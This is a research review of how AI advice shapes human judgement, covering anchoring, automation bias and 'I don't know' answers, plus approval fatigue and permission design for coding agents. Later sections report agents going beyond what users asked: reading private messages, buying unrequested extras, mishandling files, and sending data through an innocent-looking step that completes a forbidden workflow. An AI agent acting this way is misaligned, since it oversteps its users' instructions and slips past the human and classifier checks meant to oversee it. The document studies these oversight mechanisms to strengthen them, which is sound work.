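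The smaller claim, that labelling changes the overall rate of attack, has held up better. Wang and Busemeyer ran three experiments with 721 students in total. In the first two, the 455 students attacked the usually bad faces 3.5 percentage points more often when they did not label them first (confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). For the usually good faces, the difference was 0.8 points and could have been zero.

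The students' labels gave them no new information. Faces of the usually bad type belonged to the bad group 60 percent of the time. Attacking paid off for 70 percent of bad faces and 30 percent of good ones, so the chance of a reward for attacking was 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54, whatever the student had just called the face. Since attacking was the better choice, labelling made decisions slightly worse on average. In the third experiment, the effect was still about 3 points when the matching action paid off 60 percent of the time, but it disappeared when that action paid off 80 percent of the time. Perhaps an interim question matters less when the right action is clearer.

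The design leaves some room for other explanations. In all three experiments, the trials without labelling came in a later block than the labelling trials used for comparison, so students had more practice by then. They also received feedback about a label only when they had given one. The effect also varied a lot between people. For the usually good faces, individual students' decisions differed between the two kinds of trial by more than chance would produce, though these differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

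The direction of the effect also depends on who is answering. In an experiment by Di Nunzio, Bruza and Sitbon that Wang and Busemeyer describe, MTurk workers judged whether news articles were about shipping, with or without first judging whether they were about crude oil. Asking about crude oil first lowered the rate of "shipping" judgements among ordinary workers and raised it among those with MTurk's "master" status. A lender could not assume that an effect found in new loan officers would have the same direction in experienced ones.

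### Markov and quantum models of an opinion

Two kinds of mathematical model make different assumptions about what happens when someone gives an opinion. In a *Markov model*, a person who has seen the AI's advice is already in a definite state, either agreeing or disagreeing, even if nobody else knows which. That state determines the probability that the person will delegate. Asking for an opinion only reveals the state, so with the five-second figures the model predicts that 46.4 percent will delegate whether or not anyone asks.

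A *quantum model* uses the rules of quantum physics to calculate probabilities. Humr, Canan and Demir (2025) point out in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* that such a model does not assume the brain is a quantum system. In this model, an undecided person is in a *superposition*, a state in which both answers remain possible and neither is yet true. Each answer has an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that answer. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can partly cancel each other out.

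If someone asks for an opinion, the person settles on one answer and the other drops out. The probabilities of the two routes to delegation then add up as usual: 0.423 through agreement and 0.040 through disagreement. If nobody asks, both routes stay open, and the model adds their amplitudes before squaring the total. This produces an extra interference term:

P(delegate) = 0.423 + 0.040 + 2 × √(0.423 × 0.040) × cos θ

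The angle θ determines how far the two amplitudes reinforce or cancel each other. Setting cos θ to about −0.2 gives the observed 41 percent. But as cos θ goes from −1 to 1, the formula gives every value from about 20 to 73 percent, so matching one gap is no evidence for it. The simplest quantum model can be tested, because it requires the delegation rates after "agree" and "disagree" to add up to 100 percent. At five seconds they add up to 74 percent, so that model fails. Humr and Canan use larger models that avoid this problem.

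Markov models can also produce a gap if the question changes how people get from an opinion to an action. Wang and Busemeyer prove that a very general class of Markov models predicts no gap if their parameters stay the same with and without the question. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) gives a classical Markov model that can reproduce any results from this kind of experiment, including those with a gap. Humr and Canan object that a Markov model whose parameters may change in this way cannot be tested. Their objection is fair, but it applies equally to a quantum model whose angle is chosen to fit the result.

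A better test is to fit each model to one set of results and then, without changing its parameters, predict another. Wang and Busemeyer did this with five parameters per model. They fitted both models to 12 results from their second experiment, with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points for the Markov model and 6.1 for the quantum model. When they predicted 24 results from the third experiment, the Markov model's error rose to 6.8 points and the quantum model's fell slightly to 5.8.

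This slightly favours the quantum model. It also predicted the gap for usually bad faces when the matching action was rewarded 60 percent of the time, which the Markov model could not. But it wrongly predicted a gap at 80 percent, and Wang and Busemeyer had constrained the quantum model's parameters in advance to produce a gap for usually bad faces and none for usually good ones. The two models fitted the full set of 36 figures about equally well.

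A 2015 experiment by Kvam and colleagues, described in *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, made a cleaner comparison. Participants watched moving dots for half a second and then heard a tone. In one condition they chose whether the dots were drifting left or right, while in the other they made a response fixed in advance. After a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, everyone rated their confidence on a scale from certainly left to certainly right. Both conditions had the same timing and a response at the tone, but only one required a decision.

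A Markov model predicts the same spread of confidence ratings whether or not people first choose left or right, if only the dots change their beliefs after the tone. But *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* reports that choosing first strengthened or weakened later confidence, depending on the delay. It also criticises the quantum model that Kvam and colleagues used, which treats the choice and the confidence rating as measurements on the same scale. The experiment is good evidence that making a choice affects later confidence, but it does not show that the quantum model is right, because it is a problem for only one class of Markov models.

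Quantum models make a more distinctive prediction when new evidence arrives after the interim opinion. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* reports that asking people for interim judgements can make them change their beliefs less as evidence comes in, and that a quantum model predicts this without fitting any parameters to the results. In the model, each answer resets the person's state to the opinion just given. Suppose the model represents belief as an arrow, and the evidence in a file turns it 60 degrees from "approve" towards "refuse". The probability of refusing is then sin² 60°, or 75 percent.

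If someone asks for an opinion halfway through, when the arrow has turned 30 degrees, the officer has a 75 percent chance of saying "approve". That answer returns the arrow to the start, and the second half of the evidence then gives only a 25 percent chance of refusal. The officer has a 25 percent chance of saying "refuse" at the halfway point, and the chance of a final refusal is then 75 percent. The overall probability of refusal is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the same evidence without the question. These figures only illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the size of the effect in a real officer.

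In *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human-AI Interactions*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023) found in an exploratory study that a quantum model predicted people's changing ratings of an AI's reliability better than a Markov model did. They suggest the quantum model may work better for ratings that swing widely within one person. That would be a reason to use the model, but it wouldn't show that asking for a rating caused the swings.

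In a 2025 paper with no new experiment, Humr, Canan and Demir argue that designers of systems with a human in the loop should use quantum models to predict how people respond to AI advice. They illustrate this with a simulation of a woman whose belief that she has Lyme disease rises and falls as she searches online. They also say the 2024 experiment shows that quantum probability describes people better than Markov models do. The experiment cannot support that claim, because chance could account for its gaps and the 2024 paper gives no measure of how well a Markov model fits the same ratings. As a useful next step, Humr and colleagues propose building interventions based on each kind of model and comparing how they affect decisions as people make them.

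### Commitment, consistency and time to think

Several ordinary psychological explanations, including commitment, could account for the same results. *Evidence or Confidence* describes research suggesting that people who feel confident in a choice stop gathering evidence, or take in only what supports it. An officer who has said "refuse" halfway through a file might therefore give less weight to a reassuring bank statement on the next page. This would explain why interim judgements slow changes of belief, without quantum mathematics.

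People may also want their actions to match what they have just said. In Humr and Canan's experiment, this would make those who agreed with the AI more likely to delegate and those who disagreed less likely. Since most people agreed, the overall delegation rate would probably rise. The gap should then be smaller when fewer people agree, and it was smallest at 15 and 20 seconds, the two intervals with the least agreement. But it was largest at five seconds, when agreement was also below average, and all seven gaps are too uncertain to support much of a pattern.

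The consistency explanation and the quantum account partly overlap. Wang and Busemeyer's quantum model includes a parameter that aligns beliefs with actions, which they justify partly by research on people's need for consistency. Without this parameter, the model predicts no gap. They also ran trials in which the computer told students which group a face belonged to, so students had no label of their own to be consistent with. With the usual 70 percent reward rate, this lowered attacks on usually bad faces by about as much as when students labelled the faces themselves. This suggests that consistency with one's own statement is not the whole explanation, although the computer's label also gave students real information about which action would be rewarded.

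Asking for an interim opinion may also change the final decision by making people think more. People who have to agree or disagree with the AI's advice probably examine it more closely than people who only acknowledge it. Humr and Canan controlled the time for the final rating, but they do not describe doing so for the first step. In the dots experiment, both conditions had the same timing, so time alone cannot explain the result, though choosing may still take more thought than making a fixed response. Closer attention also fits the face results poorly, because it should have helped students recognise the usually bad faces and attack them more often. Instead, they attacked less often after labelling, and their labels were about the same whether or not they expected to choose an action afterwards.

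The lender could separate some of these explanations by testing three versions of its checkpoint. Some officers would say whether they agree with the proposal, others would spend the same time listing the main facts in the file, and the rest would wait for that long. If listing facts changed decisions as much as giving an opinion did, thinking about the file would be the more likely cause. If only giving an opinion changed them, the lender could then add a new document after the opinion. If commitment were the cause, officers who had given an opinion would respond less to the document, whereas a desire for consistency could affect their decisions even without a new document.

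## Does it matter whether the person or the AI answers first?

If people are reluctant to drop an opinion once they have given it, a lender could try to counter automation bias by having its officers judge each application before they see the system's proposal. In the best experiment on this with experts, those who answered first followed the AI less, but they seem to have done so whether it was right or wrong.

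Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and put a red flag next to those that scored 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this advice with the X-ray. The other eight first made a provisional diagnosis and could revise their diagnosis after seeing the advice.

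| | AI advice at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a flagged finding as present | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings | 76% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Called the AI useful on an X-ray | 36% | 17% |

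*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree, so that the right answer is clearer.

The gap in overall agreement is only two points, partly because most findings are absent from any one X-ray. The AI flagged 11 percent of possible findings, and radiologists would agree with it about many of the rest without any advice. The six-point gap on flagged findings is a better measure of the AI's influence. Both gaps are statistically significant only by the study's lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10 percent level.

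Findings close to the cut-off provide better evidence that the flags themselves had an effect. A finding with a score of 59 percent is almost as likely to be present as one with 61 percent, but only the second gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the advice at once marked 20 percent of the findings just below the cut-off as present and 48 percent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For those who answered first, the jump was 15 points, from 25 to 40 percent. Some of that smaller jump probably has another cause, because these radiologists had already answered when the flags appeared and rarely changed their answers. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is therefore a better estimate of the extra effect of seeing a flag while still deciding.

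The flags had the most influence on findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this is because the radiologists put more effort into the critical ones. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

Having people answer before the AI made no detectable difference to their overall accuracy, which was 90 percent when they answered first and 91 percent when they didn't. The AI alone scored 94 percent. But accuracy is a crude measure here, because marking every finding as absent would have scored 93 percent.

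### An anchor of one's own

The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5 percent of the time. Answering first guards against anchoring on the AI's advice, but it seems to make people anchor on their own answer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists in this experiment, so keeping their own answers was often a mistake.

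The order may also affect how people respond to disagreement with the AI. The radiologists could say that they would want a colleague's opinion on a finding. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the advice at once asked for a second opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Perhaps conflicting advice raises more doubt in someone who has not yet decided. But the standard errors for critical findings are 7 and 6 percentage points, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

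Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although the researchers had expected the extra step to take longer. The experiment had so few participants, and their average times varied so much (from about one minute to more than six), that it could have missed a difference of a minute or more. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

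How firmly people hold on to a first answer seems to depend on how sure they were of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, so they must have revised far more readily than the radiologists did. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42 percent. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, the experiment cannot show what effect the order had, but it suggests that people who know they are guessing are not strongly attached to their first answer.

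In the experiments by Rader, Soll and Larrick described earlier, however, seeing the advice first made people less likely to end up close to it. One possible reason is that those participants estimated numbers, so they could move slightly away from the advice, whereas a radiologist can only mark a finding as present or absent. Until someone tests both kinds of judgement in one experiment, it would be unwise to assume that answering first always makes people follow advice less.

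The kind of source matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied AI summaries of customer reviews like those on Amazon. They asked 278 people to rate four products, first from the seller's description alone. Half then saw an AI summary, rated the product again, read four customer reviews and gave a final rating. The others saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers had edited each summary into a positive and a negative version, so that a summary could contradict the reviews.

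The AI summary moved people's attitude to the product in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the customer reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as anchoring on whichever source came first, but the reviews should then also have had less influence when they came second. The results better fit a narrower interpretation, that participants gave an AI summary much less weight once they had read what customers wrote.

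All participants also gave a rating between the two sources, which might itself have made them less willing to change their minds. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same rating did not reduce the influence of the reviews. The lender faces a similar choice if its system summarises each application. The experiment suggests that loan officers would be less influenced by the summary if they read the documents first, although choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend is very different from deciding on a loan.

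The lender also couldn't find this out by asking its officers what had influenced them. The AI summary influenced people more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 percent.

### Cognitive forcing

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. Other examples are a delay before the advice appears and a button people must click to see it.

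An online experiment compared all three forcing functions with advice that appeared immediately. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for three quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people with a forcing function and 49 percent for people with no AI. The forcing functions therefore recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

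Across all the meals, however, people picked the right ingredient 56 percent of the time with immediate advice and 57 percent with a forcing function. These averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit when it was wrong. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other, and waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button does not commit a person to an answer, so the benefit may come from extra thought rather than from answering first.

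Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested the order on a task much closer to the lender's. In March 2019, 732 online workers estimated the chance that borrowers would default on real loans, and 1,156 estimated the chance that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. Some saw an algorithm's estimate at once, some found it already filled in on the form, and some made a prediction alone before they saw it. Each prediction earned a score of

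1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. For example, a prediction of 30 percent for someone who repaid scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

People who predicted alone first had the best average score in both tasks. Participants in the pretrial task averaged 0.768 and the algorithm alone scored 0.803, so there was little room for a large improvement. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain from answering first marginal, and note that their similar 2021 experiment found no anchoring and no difference in accuracy. The people who answered first also considered every case twice, which might have helped them a little even without advice.

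Green and Chen found that no design made people rely on the algorithm more when it was accurate and less when it was not, and that participants could not judge how accurate their own predictions were. The participants were laypeople, and loan officers may do better, but the lender cannot assume that answering first will make its officers better at judging when to rely on the algorithm.

The lender gains from asking officers to answer first if this prevents them from adopting more wrong proposals than right ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, there are 100 that officers working alone would get right and the AI gets wrong, and 120 that they would get wrong and the AI gets right. If officers who see the AI's proposal immediately adopt 30 of those wrong proposals and 60 of the right ones, the AI adds 30 correct decisions. If answering first halves both numbers, the gain falls to 15.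 If it instead reduces the wrong adoptions to 10 and the right ones only to 55, the gain rises to 45.

The case for asking officers first is stronger when the AI is weak. If the AI were wrong in most of its disagreements with officers, even officers who always ignored it would usually do better than officers who followed it. A lender that has just installed a system, and does not know how accurate it is on the lender's own applicants, therefore has more reason to ask officers first than one that has checked its system for years.

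Having to answer first can also put people off using the AI. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier evidence that cognitive forcing reduces people's trust in an AI assistant and their willingness to work with it. The radiologists in their own study seemed less willing to use the tool in their daily work if they had answered first, though that difference could be due to chance. Officers who find the extra step pointless may learn to enter any answer just to see the AI's proposal.

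### How strongly advice pulls experts

Rosbach and colleagues collected tumour-cell estimates from pathologists who first worked alone and then, two weeks later, had the AI's figure in view throughout, as in a workflow where the AI answers first. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the pathologist's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

The two-week gap makes it less likely that experts remembered and repeated their earlier figures. It does not control for the order of the rounds, because everyone worked alone first and so had more practice and had already seen every image by the second round. An expert's estimates also vary from day to day, and the gap does not remove that variation.

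That variation also affects the weights. Suppose an image contains 40 percent tumour cells, an expert first estimates 30, and the AI's figure is 42. On a second look without any advice, the expert might well come closer to 40, because 30 was an unusually poor guess. The model would count this change as the AI's influence because it was towards the AI's figure. The weight of 0.44 therefore probably overstates the influence of the advice itself, although that influence is unlikely to be zero.

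Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. Under this time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. Experts may have relied more on the advice because they had no time to check it. But hurried experts were also less accurate when they worked alone, and a less accurate first estimate would get a lower weight in the model even if time pressure did not make the advice more influential.

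Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, with wrong advice replacing a correct judgement in 7 percent of estimates (19 of 280) in each case. These estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. But with only 19 errors in each group and a wide spread in their size, the difference could be due to chance.

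Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. This protects them from bad advice, but as with the radiologists, it may also lead them to ignore good advice.

Other medical studies give some idea of how typical these errors are. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements at rates of 6 to 11 percent in several medical fields. They also quote a pooled estimate, credited to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice from decision support makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. If this is a relative increase, a clinician who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 when the advice is wrong. The estimate covers tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs.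 It may not apply to the language models that many clinicians can now consult, which came later and, unlike older warning systems, give fluent reasons for their answers.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes need to report that a file does not contain enough information to support any decision. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

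In the fourth study, with 853 people, half saw the AI's answer appear automatically next to the question. They declined to answer 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without it. They also answered correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without it, so some of them must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

Financial incentives helped a little. Other participants in the same study gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They declined 39 percent of the time when they did not see the AI's answer and 7 percent when they did. The incentives doubled the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 percent among people who saw the AI's answer, but did not change it among those who did not.

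Participants may have been delegating sensibly when they stopped declining to answer, even though the AI's advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but participants did not know how the researchers had picked the questions, and someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time has good reason to use its answer. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The experiments show that people did not notice when the advice was bad, and that they stopped declining as a result. The researchers say they have not tested an AI that is usually right, so the experiments do not show that people would be wrong to behave the same way with one.

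Making the advice optional gave almost no protection. In the third study, people had to request the AI's answer, and those without payments did so for 5.3 of the 6 questions on average. They declined to answer 2 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent among people who had no AI. A button that reveals the advice on request is a standard forcing function, but it can only work if people sometimes don't press it.

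The second study also contains an unplanned example of reactivity. It asked participants to rate their confidence after every answer, and even those without AI or payments declined to answer only 17 percent of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, so they removed it from the third study, where the equivalent group declined 32 percent of the time. That is a large difference for a question that provides no information about films, but the two groups came from separate samples, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

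None of the five experiments asked people to commit to an answer, or to "I don't know", before the AI's answer became available. The lender could try this by hiding the system's proposal until an officer has recorded whether the file contains enough information. An officer who has just written that the latest payslip is missing may find it harder to click "agree", and the missing payslip would be on record either way.

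## Does the form of a review request change what people let through?

If disagreeing requires an officer to write down what is missing from a file, while agreeing takes one click, the officer has a reason to agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested whether this kind of extra work affects reviewers' answers in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, participants saw a table and one figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. Half could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

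The researchers wrote the AI's answers, so they knew which were wrong. They also varied whether the first three answers were all correct or all wrong, and whether participants could earn a bonus, which made eight conditions. The results cover the next seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who only had to click, so false alarms must have fallen by more than missed errors rose. If they missed an extra 3 percent of the errors, for example, their false alarm rate must have dropped by about 9 points. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors in their abstract, but they found no difference in accuracy once they accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they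 spent.

One table may account for much of that drop. The AI's figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but only 21 percent of participants accepted it, because most of them didn't know the reporting rules needed to recognise it as correct. This table probably produced most of the false alarms. Some unsure participants may have accepted the figure just to avoid typing another, and so got it right by luck. A lender that requires officers to give a written reason for overruling the system should therefore expect fewer overrulings, but it shouldn't assume that the ones that disappear were mistaken. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them, so that nobody saves work by agreeing.

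The bonus had no consistent effect, but a larger one might have worked. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, an average of 7.5 pence per person. Whether the AI's first three answers were right or wrong also made no difference.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. This is only a correlation, and just 1,230 participants had taken the survey. Those who had not taken it performed like the participants who liked AI, when one might expect them to be closer to the average. The researchers recruited them separately, so they may have differed from the start. Answering questions about AI may also have made people warier of it a week later.

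The type of error mattered far more than the form of the request. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits mixed up, about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, and 31 percent of those that broke the reporting rules. Changing the form of the request can do little to help reviewers who don't know what counts as a mistake.

### One prompt after another

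Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before running a command, which can mean hundreds of requests a day. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as they answer more requests.

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. In August, the company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, would replace most permission prompts. It presented the experiment to justify this change to its own product.

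Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

A weak reviewer can still be useful by catching what a stronger one misses, but the testers rarely did. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier stopped would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

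Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command would appear. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, and they may have read less carefully from the start.

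The test setting may have made testers more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them (though not on what), or less careful, because they had no files of their own to lose. The experiment also has no figure for harmless commands that the testers or the classifier stopped, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

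Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic interprets the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of the commands if that share were harmless. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting a plan is an easy way to redirect the agent. The two figures therefore don't show that users would reject more commands if the prompts were rarer.

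Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the systems caught all ten in each mode but flagged 160 sessions in total with manual approval and 400 in auto mode, about 6 and 2.5 percent of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful, even though both modes were equally safe.

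Many users turn off the prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62 percent had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often either practice leads to harm.

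### Rules set in advance

A person could instead decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, including booking a ride to the airport and answering a dinner invitation. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

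One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. Participants in a third group set their own rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose whether the assistant could do each of these freely, only after asking, or never.

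| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | Own rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excessive activity than people who approved every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

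But choosing "ask" cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the first group also decided case by case and approved far fewer of the same actions. Part of the gap at the prompt comes from selection, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, and the people who did get prompts were probably more willing to approve. Even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60 percent of the excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40 percent in the first.

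Approval fatigue is also an unlikely explanation. People with their own rules saw fewer prompts, and more than half of those prompts were about excessive actions. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already taken a precaution. If so, being asked to set a rule changed their later decisions without giving them any information about the actions. Yan's experiment cannot test this, because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

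Participants sometimes went against preferences they had stated before the task, when everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. People with their own rules later received 56 prompts about excessive actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. Most also chose "ask" for private data, although "never" would have blocked both excessive actions in that category without blocking anything useful. They could not have known this in advance, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

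Yan added more participants to the rules group after the original random assignment. Among those recruited earlier, the gap was 25 points, with a confidence interval of 10 to 40, but only 16 of them had set their own rules. Yan also preregistered tests for effects in a particular direction and did not find them, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the apparent harm from advance rules.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

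Yan's participants blocked 60 percent of excessive actions when they had to approve every action, even though none of them worked in software. Anthropic's professional testers stopped 14 percent of dangerous commands. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

Yan's participants had no other task, and their instructions said that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work, and each prompt delayed them. A reviewer with another task to finish gains more from a quick approval.

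The requests also differed in how often something was wrong. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were excessive, while a tester might see dozens of harmless commands before the single dangerous one. People who have learned that nearly every request is harmless have less reason to read the next one. Yan's descriptions were also in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", whereas even a programmer can find a shell command hard to interpret.

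The eight questions before Yan's task probably helped too. They described an assistant that buys optional extras, posts publicly or opens financial accounts without being asked, and the simulated assistant then did almost exactly that. Anthropic, by contrast, did not tell its testers what to look for.

Finally, the two experiments counted different things. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, so every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as excessive if the tasks did not call for it, though some participants may have wanted it. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88 percent allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call raises the group's blocking rate from 60 to 68 percent.

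So neither figure is a general estimate of how well people review an AI's actions. A loan officer whose only job is to review doubtful applications is more like Yan's participants, and one who answers pop-up requests while serving customers is more like Anthropic's testers.

### What the request shows

A request can look harmless because it doesn't show the reason to refuse it. For example, a user might ask an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to object.

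Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960. Each volunteer used only one kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
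|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement was an informational effect, meaning it came from showing reviewers more facts. The full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 points compared with the short description. The standard error is probably somewhat more than 6 points, because each reviewer made six decisions about unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues do not say whether they assigned reviewers to the prompts at random.

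The prompts in the last two rows presented the same facts in different forms. The prompt in the last row put the user's instructions at the top and stated in one place what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from individual invoice rows. After adjustment, reviewers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with this prompt than with the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Organising the facts may help, but this experiment was too small to show it. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

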